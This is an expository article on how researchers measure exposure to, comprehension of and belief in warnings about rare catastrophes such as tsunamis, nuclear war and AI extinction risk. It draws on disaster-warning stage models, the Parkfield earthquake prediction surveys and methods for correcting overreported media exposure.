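# Measuring Public Uptake of Warnings About Rare Catastrophic Risks: Exposure, Comprehension and Belief

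## Exposure, comprehension and belief as three separate measurements

Governments, scientific bodies and campaigners sometimes warn the public about rare catastrophic risks, which are possible events that would do very great harm but are so unlikely or unprecedented that few people can judge them from experience. Examples include great earthquakes, tsunamis, nuclear war and the loss of human control over advanced AI. Sociologists of disaster, specialists in risk communication and opinion pollsters study how many people encountered a warning (exposure), how many of those understood it (comprehension), and how many accepted it (belief). "Uptake" is the overall result of the three. It does not include acting on the warning, and a warning can have high uptake and still be false.

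Published polls often measure only belief. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered US voters, fielded between May 29 and June 3, 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The other 73% may include people who never encountered the warning, people who took it for a warning about lost jobs, and people who understood it and thought it was nonsense. Raising the figure would require wider distribution for the first group, plainer wording for the second, and better evidence or a more trusted messenger for the third, but the poll result doesn't show how large each group is.

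The figure also doesn't show how much the believers care. Only 6% of the same voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction possible without ranking AI that high. Jain's title describes this as not caring. That may be hasty, since a voter can fully accept a warning and still rank prices or health care first because she doesn't see what her vote could do about AI. Surveys need to ask about priority separately from belief.

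### What each term covers

Suppose a seaside town puts up a notice beside its beach. The notice says that the beach is in a tsunami zone, that a tsunami is unlikely on any given day, and that after a long or strong earthquake people should walk uphill at once without waiting for a siren.

Exposure means having seen or heard the warning through any channel. A swimmer who read a warning board at the beach has been exposed, and so has her neighbour, who never goes there but heard about the warning over dinner. A man who jogs past the board every morning without looking at it has not been exposed.

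Comprehension means being able to give the content of the warning correctly: what could happen, to whom, how likely it is, and what people should do. A reader can get some of these parts right and others wrong. The swimmer may know that a wave could come and that it would flood the beach, and still expect a siren first. She would honestly say she understood the notice, so asking people whether they understood is a poor test. Short messages can easily fail to convey who is at risk. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public alerts, describes a study in which Bean, Liu and colleagues showed people mock phone alerts of 90 characters and mock Twitter messages of 140. Most participants could not tell whether the hazard would affect them.

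Belief means accepting the content as true or credible. A fisherman who has watched the same calm bay for forty years may be able to recite the notice word for word and still not believe it. *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1993) makes the same distinction between comprehension and belief. The first of its seven criteria is comprehension, whether the audience understands the content, and the second is agreement, whether the audience accepts the message's recommendation or interpretation.

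Measuring exposure, comprehension and belief separately affects what counts as success. In the National Academies report *Improving Risk Communication*, the Committee on Risk Perception and Communication noted that some people call risk communication successful when recipients accept the views or arguments put to them, but the committee declined to judge it that way. By that standard, the warning failed in the same way with the fisherman and the jogger. Separate measurements show that the warning reached the fisherman and that he understood it, so its distribution and wording succeeded. He still disagrees with it, and he could be right.

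Warnings travel through formal channels, which are official or institutional, and informal ones, which run through other people. Formal channels include agency alerts, government brochures, town notice boards and statements from scientific bodies. Informal channels include conversation, rumour and social media posts. One warning often travels through both, and its meaning can change on the way. The National Academies cite research, presented by Parker of the RAND Corporation, on alerts aimed at small zones. Recipients forwarded the alerts to people outside the zone, so someone told to shelter in place might also get a friend's message to evacuate. That person's exposure is higher than the agency planned, and her comprehension may well be worse.

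A conditional rate is the share of people who pass a stage among those who passed the previous one. If 300 people came across the notice and 270 of them can state its content, the conditional rate for comprehension is 90%, regardless of the town's population.

### Two invented populations with the same uptake

The following figures are invented. In population A the warning reaches 80% of people, 60% of those understand it, and 50% of those who understand believe it. In population B it reaches only 30%, but 90% of those understand it and 90% of those who understand believe it. Uptake is the product of the three rates:

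uptake = (share exposed) × (share who understand, among the exposed) × (share who believe, among those who understand)

If 80% of people in place A are exposed to a warning, 60% of those exposed understand it, and 50% of those who understand it believe it, then 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 24% of the population believes it. If the corresponding rates in place B are 30%, 90% and 90%, the result is 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 24.3%. A pollster who asked only about belief would report 24% in both places.

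| Invented example, per 1,000 people | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Met the warning | 800 | 300 |
| Met it and understood it | 480 | 270 |
| Met it, understood it and believed it | 240 | 243 |
| Uptake if everyone met it | 30% | 81% |
| Uptake if everyone who met it understood it | 40% | 27% |
| Uptake if everyone who understood it believed it | 48% | 27% |

B's main loss is at exposure, where 700 of 1,000 people drop out. A's main loss depends somewhat on how it is counted. More people drop out at comprehension (320) than at belief (240), but that is partly because more people were left to lose at comprehension. Belief has the lowest conditional rate. As the lower half of the table shows, A's uptake would double to 48% if everyone who understood the warning believed it, but would rise only to 40% if everyone exposed to the warning understood it. For deciding where to spend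 effort, A's main loss is therefore at belief. Sending the same warning to more people, the obvious step in B, would add at most six points in A.

Among people exposed to the warning, 60% in A understand it, against 90% in B. The order reverses when everyone is counted, with 48% understanding it in A and 27% in B, so a survey that put the comprehension questions to everyone might lead a reader to conclude wrongly that A's public reads more carefully.

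These projections assume that newly reached people would respond like those already reached, which may not hold in real populations. B's 300 might be enthusiasts who went looking for the warning. If the other 700 understood and believed it at A's rates instead, reaching all of them would add 210 believers and bring B's uptake to about 45%, rather than 81%. High conditional rates after narrow exposure therefore deserve some suspicion.

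In real polls, too, groups can start with similar levels of concern and later diverge. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Liberals may have encountered more warnings over that period, or they may have found the same warnings more credible. Distinguishing these explanations would require questions about exposure and comprehension in both years.

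### Why rare catastrophes are harder to measure than familiar hazards

Everything so far also applies to warnings about common risks, such as icy roads. Rare catastrophes add difficulties, most of which concern belief.

Hardly anyone has personal experience of a rare catastrophe to draw on. Suppose a large tsunami strikes a given town with a chance of 1 in 500 each year. About 85% of people who spent eighty years there would never see one (0.998 multiplied by itself eighty times is roughly 0.85). A fisherman who has worked there for forty years should expect to have seen no such tsunami, whether the warning notice is right or wrong. No living person has experienced a nuclear war between great powers or a catastrophe from advanced AI, so a researcher cannot compare the beliefs of people who have been through one with the beliefs of people who have not.

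Feedback is slow for the same reason. Weather forecasters and the public learn within hours whether a tornado followed a warning, and forecasters can track how many tornadoes they caught and how often they raised a false alarm. With the 1-in-500 tsunami, there is a 98% chance of ten quiet years even if the risk is real. A resident who initially gave even odds to "the notice is right" and "there is no risk at all" should, after those ten years, lower their belief in the notice only to about 49.5%. In practice people's beliefs may move much further, but investigators have no event to check them against. Physical signs are often missing as well. The National Academies report that people are more likely to see a need for protective action when something in their surroundings reinforces the presence of the hazard. Heavy rain does this for a flood warning, but a war that has not begun gives no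 sign as obvious.

Probabilities also make comprehension and belief hard to measure. The rarest events have very small probabilities, and a respondent who cannot picture the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 cannot report a belief that separates them. Other probabilities are large and disputed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed the odds of an AI catastrophe that leading researchers give as 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Investigators need to choose one speaker's version of the warning before they can measure whether respondents understand or believe it.

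The way a question treats probability can even cause believers to be counted as disbelievers. A voter who has read and fully accepts a researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from AI should answer no when asked whether such extinction is likely, because 10% is not likely. A poll like Jain's would count her in the 73%, along with people who think the idea absurd. When a warning concerns a modest probability of enormous harm, as warnings about rare catastrophes usually do, people can believe it without thinking the event will probably happen.

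Last, questions about belief often have no agreed right answer. Comprehension can be scored against the text of the warning, so an interviewer can check whether a respondent knows that some researchers put the odds at 10% or more. The interviewer has no such standard for judging whether those researchers are right. The tsunami notice is a partial exception, because engineers can map the flood zone and a resident's belief that her house is outside it can be checked against the map.

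The usual ways to judge the accuracy of risk beliefs without a known correct answer tend to fail for the largest catastrophes. Weinstein and Sandman proposed checking whether people who face a higher dose of a hazard perceive a greater risk than people who face a lower one, which they called dose-response consistency. This works for hazards like radon gas, because levels differ between houses, and to some extent for tsunamis, because some people live nearer the sea. For human extinction, everyone has more or less the same dose, so there is no second group to compare. A related check of theirs compares people who face a more dangerous hazard with people who face a less dangerous one, but it requires a ranking of the hazards, which is what is in dispute. Investigators can still measure acceptance, meaning whether people hold the content of the warning to be true or credible, though this describes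 public belief and does not assess the risk itself.

### Belief that did not come from the warning

The multiplication above assumes that people understand a warning only after meeting it and believe it only after understanding it, but people can also come to believe in a risk by other routes. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose chief worry was losing his job, brought up the film "Terminator", in which, he recalled, "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to that. This is one man's remark, so it doesn't show how common the connection is, but it does show how someone could arrive at the idea of lethal AI without meeting any researcher's statement. Such a person would count in the poll's 27%, so an analyst who credited all believers to the warning would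 overestimate its effect. Analysts can avoid this by estimating belief separately among people who met the warning and people who did not.

Axios reported on September 9, 2026 that millions of people had learned that week that AI researchers debate the odds of human extinction, after a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. "Millions" is the reporter's word, not a survey estimate. If it is even roughly right, many Americans had not heard the researchers' odds when Jain's interviews took place three months earlier, and some of the 27% already thought extinction likely without having heard them. A few respondents may have first heard of the idea from the poll question itself.

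People can also believe a warning that they have misunderstood. Android Central reported on a survey of 1,770 US adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo in October 2025, in which most respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, so at least 11% of respondents must have given both answers. The two answers need not contradict each other, since an AI less intelligent than people could still launch missiles. But researchers' warnings are chiefly about systems that surpass human intelligence, so respondents who gave both answers were probably agreeing with a different warning, perhaps one they came up with themselves.

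The stages also do not always come in order. People who receive an alert commonly check it with others before they accept it or act on it. Disaster researchers call this milling, and the National Academies include understanding and believing in the process. A beachgoer may dismiss the notice at first, ask a neighbour about it, learn that the siren is not part of the plan, and believe the notice by evening. An interviewer at noon would record that she had misread the notice and did not believe it, though by nine that evening she would have passed all three stages.

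## Models that divide the reception of a warning into stages

Disaster researchers, psychologists and political scientists have divided the path from message to belief into steps in different ways. A survey based on one of their models usually doesn't measure the steps that the model leaves out.

### Six stages from disaster research

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), written for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings. From these, Mileti and Sorensen drew a sequence of six stages that people go through: hearing, understanding, believing, personalizing, deciding and responding, and confirming.

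Hearing can fail because a siren is out of range, or because someone leaves the television on without listening to it. The 1990 definition of understanding covers whatever meaning a person attaches to the message, whether or not the sender intended it. If one person takes a flood warning to mean a high wall of water and another pictures runoff around the ankles, both have understood it. Comprehension, in the sense of getting the content right, is a stricter test. A survey that followed the 1990 definition could report high understanding in a town where most people had misinterpreted the warning.

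Believing means deciding that the warning is real and its contents accurate. Personalizing means working out what the danger implies for oneself, one's family or one's group. A resident can believe a flood forecast but assume it concerns only the houses further down the hill. People then decide what to do and try to do it, though a family that has decided to leave may stay to look for a missing pet. Confirming is last on the list but happens throughout, as people check what they heard by calling relatives and trying other stations.

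Mileti and Sorensen sort the influences on this process into sender factors and receiver factors. Sender factors are the warning's content, style, channels, frequency and source. Receiver factors describe the audience and its surroundings, such as heavy rain outside, friends nearby, a car to leave in, memories of an earlier disaster, or deafness. Almost the same factors affected understanding, believing, personalizing and responding. This is a problem for a stage model, because knowing which factors helped people through the stages gives little clue to where others stopped.

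The 200 studies support the parts of the sequence better than the sequence as a whole. Mileti and Sorensen knew of no study that had measured every factor and tested them together, and they said that nobody could yet call the model scientific fact. Few researchers had asked why some people never hear a warning, possibly because many assumed that people would hear any warning an agency issued. The studies also deal with emergencies that threaten whole communities, usually soon, so people may not treat a warning about the next thirty years the same way.

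### The Protective Action Decision Model

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on much of the same research but divides the early steps more finely. It starts from warnings, environmental cues such as the roar of a tornado, and social cues such as neighbours packing their cars. Before a warning can have any effect, a person has to receive it, pay attention to it and comprehend it. Comprehension here means understanding only the literal meaning of the words, so a listener who does not know what a "millirem" (a unit of radiation dose) is will fail at this step.

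Their example of Saragosa, Texas, shows why the early steps need separate questions. English-language radio carried tornado warnings, but residents who listened to Spanish-language stations missed them. If they had tuned in to English-language radio, those who spoke only Spanish would have received the warnings but not comprehended them. A survey that asked only whether people knew a tornado was coming would not have distinguished between these two failures.

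After understanding a warning, people form perceptions of the threat, the protective actions they could take, and the "stakeholders", meaning the authorities, scientists, news media, employers and households with a part in dealing with the hazard. Perceptions of stakeholders include whether an agency seems expert and trustworthy, and who people think is responsible for protection.

Belief comes next, at the start of decision making. In a step that Lindell and Perry call risk identification, people ask, "Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?" Lindell and Perry call the answer a threat belief. People then ask whether they need to protect themselves, a step called risk assessment, which includes personalization. Finally, they look for possible actions, compare them, and decide whether to act at once.

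The question for risk identification combines the claim that the threat is real with the claim that it deserves attention. A survey that copied the wording would mix belief with priority, so it would count a fisherman who accepts that large tsunamis happen but has other worries as a disbeliever.

### Reception multiplied by yielding

The psychologist William McGuire studied persuasion more generally, and in the late 1960s he compressed the early steps into two:

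probability of influence = probability of reception × probability of yielding

Reception covers attending to a message and comprehending it. Yielding means that people who received the message come to agree with it. The arithmetic is the same as for uptake, except that exposure and comprehension are combined into a single stage.

McGuire saw that one trait can push the two probabilities in opposite directions. People who know a lot about a subject follow news about it and understand what they read, which raises reception. They also have counterarguments ready, which lowers yielding. In the invented figures below, the middle group changes its mind most often.

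| Invented example | Receive the message | Yield, among receivers | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Some knowledge | 55% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Much knowledge | 90% | 20% | 18% |

These figures lie on two straight lines, reception = 0.2 + 0.7k and yielding = 0.8 − 0.6k, where k is knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. The product of reception and yielding, 0.16 + 0.44k − 0.42k², rises until k reaches about 0.52 and then falls.

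The peak moves when the reach of the message changes. Suppose a huge campaign lifts reception to 90% in every group and leaves yielding unchanged. The shares who change their minds become 72%, 45% and 18%, so the least knowledgeable now change most. An analyst comparing surveys from before and after the campaign might conclude that educated people had turned against the warning, although nobody had changed how they judged it.

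The hump depends on knowledge making people harder to persuade, which is plausible for contested political claims but less so for flood warnings. Mileti and Sorensen list prior knowledge of a hazard among the things that help people process and respond to a warning. If knowledge makes people more likely both to receive a warning and to accept it once received, the best informed should be the most likely to accept it, unless they already did so years ago.

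In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller turned McGuire's idea into a theory of how people answer surveys, called the receive-accept-sample model. People receive a message when they encounter and comprehend it. They then accept or reject it, and those who know more about politics are better at noticing when a message conflicts with their existing leanings. What they accept accumulates as "considerations", or reasons to lean one way or the other. Survey respondents have no finished opinion to report, so they sample the considerations that happen to come to mind and answer from those.

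Suppose a resident has accepted six considerations about the tsunami notice, four in its favour and two against. If three come to mind at random and she goes with the majority, she will say she believes the notice in 80% of interviews. If an earlier question has just reminded her of one of the two reasons for doubt, the figure drops to 60%, even though she has learned nothing new and has not reconsidered the notice. The disaster models have no stage in which people recall considerations to answer a question, so a researcher who relies on them alone could mistake a change in the questionnaire for a change in belief.

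### People who have never heard of it

Many people have given no thought to a rare catastrophe. Neil Weinstein and Peter Sandman, whose criteria for risk messages put comprehension ahead of agreement, gave these people their own stage in the Precaution Adoption Process Model, which describes how someone comes to take a precaution. They applied the model to testing homes for radon gas. People in stage one have never heard of the issue, and people in stage two have heard of it but never thought about acting. The remaining five stages are for people who are deciding whether to act, have decided against it, have decided to act, are acting, or are keeping up the precaution.

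An interviewer can apply the first stage by first asking whether the respondent has heard of the issue. This separates people who reject the warning from people who say "unlikely" only because the question is new to them. However, the model has no stage for believing the warning or for understanding it correctly. Someone in stage two could firmly believe the warning but have other things to worry about.

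Lindell and Perry point out that the stages in their own model may take minutes in an emergency, while those in the Precaution Adoption Process Model are more likely to take months or years. The slower timetable seems a better fit for a warning about nuclear war or a great earthquake. Lindell and Perry also note that health professionals tailor their messages to people at different stages, whereas emergency managers usually address everyone at once. Warnings about rare catastrophes also usually go to everyone at once.

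| Model | Exposure | Comprehension | Belief | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-stage warning sequence | Hearing, including listening | Understanding, whether right or wrong | Believing | Personalizing |
| Protective Action Decision Model | Reception, then attention | Comprehension of the literal words | Risk identification | Risk assessment |
| Reception and yielding | Reception | Part of reception | Yielding | No separate step |
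| Receive-accept-sample | Reception | Part of reception | Acceptance, then sampling when asked | No separate step |
| Precaution Adoption Process Model | Never heard of it, or heard of it | No separate step | No separate step | Partly, in becoming engaged |

### The Parkfield earthquake prediction

An earthquake forecast in California gave researchers the chance to follow one warning through several of these stages. In April 1985 the US Geological Survey announced a better than 90% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 would strike the Parkfield section of the San Andreas fault by 1993, and said that it might be larger. In the spring of 1988 the state's Office of Emergency Services posted a brochure to about 122,000 households, covering the whole area that a magnitude 7 earthquake would threaten. The brochure explained the prediction, described a possible 72-hour warning, and recommended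 precautions. (The predicted earthquake missed its date by a wide margin. A magnitude 6 earthquake struck Parkfield in 2004.)

For *Risk Communication and Public Response to the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Mileti, Fitzpatrick and Farhar (1990) sent questionnaires to households in three towns, using the mailing list for the brochure. Coalinga and Paso Robles are both about 25 miles from the predicted epicentre, but Coalinga had suffered a damaging earthquake in 1983. Taft is about 75 miles away and had no such recent experience. Comparing Coalinga with Paso Robles shows roughly the effect of experience, and comparing Paso Robles with Taft shows the effect of distance. Because there is only one town of each kind, the comparisons can't separate these effects from other differences between the towns.

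| | Coalinga | Paso Robles | Taft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households in the final sample | 662 | 887 | 756 |
| Questionnaires returned | 347 | 357 | 234 |
| Response rate | 52.4% | 40.2% | 31.0% |
| Had heard of the prediction | 94% | 86% | 65% |
| Said the brochure had reached them | 83% | 71% | 49% |
| Recalled both damage estimates | about 20% | 18% | 13% |

The response rates fall in the same order as awareness. People who ignored the brochure probably tended to ignore the questionnaire too, so the true share who had heard of the prediction may be lower than the table suggests, especially in Taft. The questionnaire was also in English only.

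Many respondents had heard about the prediction but did not know what it said. In every town, fewer than half could accurately recall any single feature of the predicted earthquake, such as its magnitude or probability. Yet most of those who remembered getting the brochure said it was understandable.

Mileti and colleagues tested the same list of influences on understanding and on perceived risk, and got nearly the same results for both. The coefficient on the brochure, which measures the strength of the association on a standard scale, was 0.42 in Coalinga, 0.40 in Paso Robles and 0.41 in Taft for understanding, and 0.42, 0.39 and 0.43 for perceived risk. They concluded that understanding, belief and personalization "were not distinguishable from one another", and that risk perception is one concept instead of a chain of separate ones.

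People may have reduced the prediction to a yes or no. A resident who had forgotten the magnitude and the probability might keep only the belief that a bad earthquake was coming, or that the scientists were guessing, and base every later answer on that belief. The poor recall is consistent with this account, but also with other explanations.

The questionnaire could have hidden real differences. The index of perceived risk added answers about belief to answers about personal harm, so it could not show the two diverging. For belief, the researchers asked whether scientists can predict earthquakes, which a resident could doubt in general while taking this forecast seriously. If the analysis included residents who had never heard of the prediction, that may also have made the stages harder to tell apart. Suppose that 65% of a town has heard of a warning and that, among those people, half understand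 it, half believe it, and understanding and belief are unrelated. Across the whole town, the two will still have a correlation of about 0.26, because the other 35% neither understand nor believe the warning.

### What led people to prepare

The same survey supplied the data for a path analysis, a set of linked regressions that estimate the strength of each arrow in a proposed causal diagram while holding the other variables constant. A path of 0.54 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the first variable goes with an increase of 0.54 standard deviations in the second. Message frequency is the number of different channels and sources from which a respondent had received the prediction, and preparation is the number of recommended precautions the respondent had taken.

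| Estimated path | Taft | Paso Robles | Coalinga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message frequency to information seeking | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Perceived risk to information seeking | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Information seeking to preparation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Perceived risk directly to preparation | not significant | 0.12 | not significant |

Mileti and Fitzpatrick (1992), in *The Causal Sequence of Risk Communication in the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, concluded that perceived risk affected action only indirectly, by leading people to look for more information. The 1990 estimates support this in Taft and Coalinga but not in Paso Robles, where the direct path from perceived risk to action is 0.12 and the indirect path is about 0.07 (the product of its two steps, 0.16 × 0.43).

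All respondents were surveyed at one time, so the causal order in the path model rests more on theory than on observed sequence. Someone who has just bolted her house to its foundation may remember more warnings because of it. Mileti and colleagues also had to leave hearing out of the model because too few respondents were unaware of the prediction. The model explained preparation much better than belief. It accounted for 28% to 35% of the variation in preparation but only 18% of the variation in perceived risk in Taft, 8% in Paso Robles and 7% in Coalinga.

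### Do people pass the stages in order?

People often skip stages or go through them out of order, as the researchers who proposed the sequences acknowledge. Mileti and Sorensen imagine a teenager who joins an evacuation to skip school and an older woman who leaves because her daughter insists. Neither needs to believe the warning. Lindell and Perry allow that a very credible or powerful source can get people to leave at once without giving a reason. Belief can also come before comprehension. A resident who trusts the fire chief may accept that his warning is true before she knows what it says.

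Researchers can also test a strict chain with survey data. If trust in an agency leads people to prepare only by raising their perceived risk, then among people with equal perceived risk, trust should make no further difference. Lindell and Perry report that few studies have tested chains of this kind, and that those studies found only partial mediation, meaning that the earlier variable kept some effect of its own. The remaining effect might pass through a variable that nobody measured, or some people might skip the middle stages and act on their impression of the source without working through what they believe about the hazard.

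None of this shows the order in which people go through the stages for a given warning. To find that out, researchers would have to interview the same people several times, starting soon after the warning first goes out. A single survey like the one at Parkfield records only what people know and believe by then, and they could have gone through the stages in different orders to get there.

### Milling and feedback

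Much of the disorder comes from milling, or checking a warning with others. According to Mileti and Sorensen, a person typically goes back through the stages each time new information arrives, and most people first respond to a warning by trying to confirm it. Telephone lines jam because so many of them call friends and relatives. In the Protective Action Decision Model, a feedback loop returns people to the start, typically through a different source and channel. Lindell and Perry mention that many residents around Mount St. Helens listened to the radio four or more times a day after the volcano's first eruptions of ash and steam.

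Milling is likely to be different when the hazard has no date. Lindell and Perry expect people without a deadline to stop actively searching and monitor the situation passively, in some cases until the disaster strikes. A person who hears a warning about nuclear war may do her checking in a few conversations spread over ten years. An interviewer who asks about the week after she heard it will find almost none of that checking.

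Milling also lets belief affect exposure. Suppose two sisters hear the same radio item about a rare danger. One finds it plausible, so she reads the articles that come her way and brings it up at work. The other thinks it silly and scrolls past. A year later the first has met the warning a dozen times and the second barely remembers it. The first sister's belief led to her greater exposure. But in a survey, people who had met the warning more often would also believe it more, and a campaigner might take this as proof that repetition persuades.

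The Parkfield paths from perceived risk to information seeking are consistent with such a loop. But the path model allowed effects in only one direction, so any effect of belief on the number of messages people noticed would have appeared as an effect of messages on belief. A simple precaution is to ask respondents whether they came across the warning by chance or looked for it.

### Using the stages without the order

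People do not always pass through the stages in order, but this is a bigger problem for theory than for measurement. An interviewer can establish whether a person has encountered a warning, can state its content, and believes it without knowing which happened first. Multiplying the conditional rates also gives the same uptake whatever order people followed. Order matters when someone forecasts the effect of a change. For example, the claim that clearer wording would add believers assumes that better comprehension leads to belief, but a person who accepted the warning out of trust might stop believing it once she understood it.

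The blurring of stages at Parkfield is a bigger worry than people who skip a step, because even an unordered checklist needs items that a survey can tell apart. The survey gives good reason to separate exposure from comprehension, since most respondents had heard of the prediction but far fewer could say what it contained. It gives little guidance on separating belief from personalization, because the index merged them. Researchers can ask about each separately and count the people who say that the danger is real but does not concern them. That group could be large in a town like Taft, 75 miles from the fault segment. It should be much smaller for a warning about human extinction, and consist mostly of people who expect to die before it happens.

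## Measuring exposure and what predicts it

The Parkfield researchers relied mostly on people's own reports of whether they had heard of the earthquake prediction. They could partly check the answers about the brochure because their questionnaires went to the same mailing list, yet only about half of the Taft respondents said they had received it. Some copies may have been lost in the mail. In other homes, someone else probably threw the brochure out, or the respondent read it and forgot. Exposure questions can therefore miss people whom a warning reached. They also count people it never reached, and research on news audiences suggests that this second error can be very large.

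### Five ways to measure exposure

Investigators have five main instruments, and they differ mostly in how far they rely on memory.

Unaided recall depends entirely on the respondent's memory. An interviewer asks which dangers the respondent has heard scientists or officials warn about, and counts the people who mention the warning without prompting. This underestimates exposure, because a woman who read the tsunami notice in June may say "wildfires" in August if there is smoke in the air. It rarely overestimates exposure, because few people name a specific warning by chance.

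In aided recall, the interviewer describes the warning and asks respondents whether they had heard of it before that day. This counts people who needed a reminder, but also people who say yes because the description sounds familiar or because yes is the easy answer. Aided recall usually overestimates exposure, although it could underestimate exposure to something forgettable, such as a dull leaflet from two years ago.

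To test recognition, the interviewer shows the actual notice or plays the broadcast. A stricter version shows four notices, three of them altered, and asks which one the respondent saw. Someone guessing will be right a quarter of the time, so the investigator can estimate how many respondents guessed. Recognition tests overstate exposure when official notices look alike. They understate it among people who got the warning second-hand, like the swimmer's neighbour, who would truthfully say she has never seen the notice.

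Delivery logs don't rely on people's memory, but they record only what a sender sent. After a nationwide test of US emergency alerts on October 4, 2023, the Federal Emergency Management Agency reported that every participating cell carrier had received the alert, but this doesn't show how many people saw it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, the 77 radio stations that would start a national broadcast directly reach over 90% of the population. That figure includes everyone within range of the signal, even people whose radios are off.

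Sign-up lists contain errors too, even though they record individual people. OPB's *Oregon emergency alert system more popular in rural areas than metro area* (2026) describes a study of the state's OR-Alert system in which enrolment exceeded 100% in Clatsop, Curry, Douglas and Lincoln counties, probably because people had signed up more than once. In the Multnomah County area, which includes Portland, enrolment was 13%, and most of those enrolled were "internal Portland employees". The area an alert reaches can also be uncertain. Douvinet, Cain and Jaffrezic (2026), in *Désactiver les alertes d’urgence sans fil*, mention a French tsunami exercise in January 2024 in which someone 20 km from the Mediterranean coast received the notification. Logs generally overstate how many people noticed a message, and they leave out everyone who heard of it from a recipient.

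Media tracking records what people's devices play or open. Around 2000, the audience-measurement company Nielsen attached meters to the televisions in about 5,000 sampled US households, and viewers pressed a button when they started and stopped watching. Konitzer et al. argue that passively collected data are less prone to errors of recall and to people's wish to look good, though they think surveys keep some important advantages. Tracking underestimates exposure across all channels because meters don't record conversations, such as those at work, but it overestimates exposure when the television plays to someone asleep. Investigators also have to find out whether that night's broadcast mentioned the warning, because the meter records only that the evening news was on.

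### Why people overstate what they have seen

The best evidence that people overstate their exposure comes from television news. Prior (2009), in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*, compared Nielsen's figures with a large election survey that asked Americans throughout 2000 how many days in the past week they had watched the national network news. He turned each answer into a daily probability, so that "two days" became 2/7, and averaged the results. For most of the year, the survey answers implied that 85 to 110 million people watched on a typical day, while Nielsen estimated 30 to 35 million. Prior also cites a radio comparison in which 35% of respondents said they listened to NPR, the US public radio network, while audience ratings implied 6%.

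Prior checked whether survey design or metering errors could explain the gap between self-reports and Nielsen's figures. Another national survey, with a more precise question and a different sampling procedure, gave nearly the same average, and phone and in-person interviews gave similar answers. Viewers forgetting to press Nielsen's button did not explain the gap either, since self-reports were still 2.6 times too high in one-person households, where the meter needs no button.

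The size of the exaggeration varied a great deal between groups.

| Group | Self-reported audience divided by Nielsen's |
|---|---|
| People aged 55 and over | about 2 |
| All adults | about 3 |
| Household income above $75,000 | 4.5 |
| Households with children | 5.5 |
| People aged 18 to 34 | more than 8 |

Dividing everyone's reported viewing by the same number would not correct the exaggeration, because the factor differs by age. Prior points out that a person over 55 who reports three days of viewing has most likely watched more than a person under 35 who reports five (about 1.5 days against 0.6, after dividing by the group factors). An analyst comparing their reports would get the order wrong, and might mistake an effect of age for an effect of the news. Prior could not work out factors by education or political interest, because Nielsen does not publish ratings for those groups.

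In separate work, Prior found no evidence that people exaggerate their news viewing to look well informed. He thinks they overestimate it because hardly anyone remembers each newscast, so they rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that a person interested in politics must watch more than she can recall. Someone who follows the news closely could likewise conclude that she must have come across a warning. Overreporting may be smaller for warnings, though, because one frightening notice is easier to remember than an ordinary newscast.

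Self-reports are better at showing change than at measuring how many people were exposed. Prior found that the survey series and the Nielsen series both rose by almost a quarter between late summer and the month of the election, although Nielsen's audience fell more steeply over the whole year. Two surveys with identical wording can therefore roughly show whether more people are hearing a warning, even if both percentages are too high.

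Some political scientists avoid self-reports by testing what people know and treating knowledge as a sign that messages got through. This works for some purposes, but a person can pass the test only if she has come across a story, paid attention to it, understood it and remembered it. The test therefore can't measure exposure separately from comprehension.

### Foil items and a correction

In a separate study of presidential debates, Prior found that many people who had not watched claimed they had. Researchers can estimate how common such claims are with a foil item. Among questions about real warnings, they include one about a warning that never existed, such as a "Coastal Surge Bulletin." Anyone who reports having encountered it is making a false claim.

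The correction also needs a detection rate, which is the share of truly exposed people who say yes when asked. Two groups contribute to the total number of yeses, namely exposed people who remember and unexposed people who claim falsely:

reported share = (true share × detection rate) + ((1 − true share) × false-claim rate)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share − false-claim rate) / (detection rate − false-claim rate)

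Suppose 50% of respondents say they have heard of the tsunami warning, 20% say they have heard of the foil, and the detection rate is 90%. The true share exposed to the warning is then (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 43%. In a town of 1,000, 386 of the 429 exposed people and 114 of the 571 unexposed people would say yes. That makes 500 people, which matches the 50% in the survey.

The answer moves a lot when the two rates move.

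| Reported | False claims | Detection | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 90% | 43% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 90% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 70% | 60% |

When the false-claim rate is 10%, false claims and forgetting cancel out, and the raw figure is correct. When people have forgotten a lot, as in the bottom row, the raw figure is too low even with the false claims included. Subtracting the foil rate without correcting for forgetting undercounts exposure.

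One way to estimate detection is to give the warning to a random group and, after roughly the same delay as in the main survey, ask whether they received it. If 180 of 200 people who received a leaflet in March say in April that they did, detection is 90% after a month, and it will be lower after a year.

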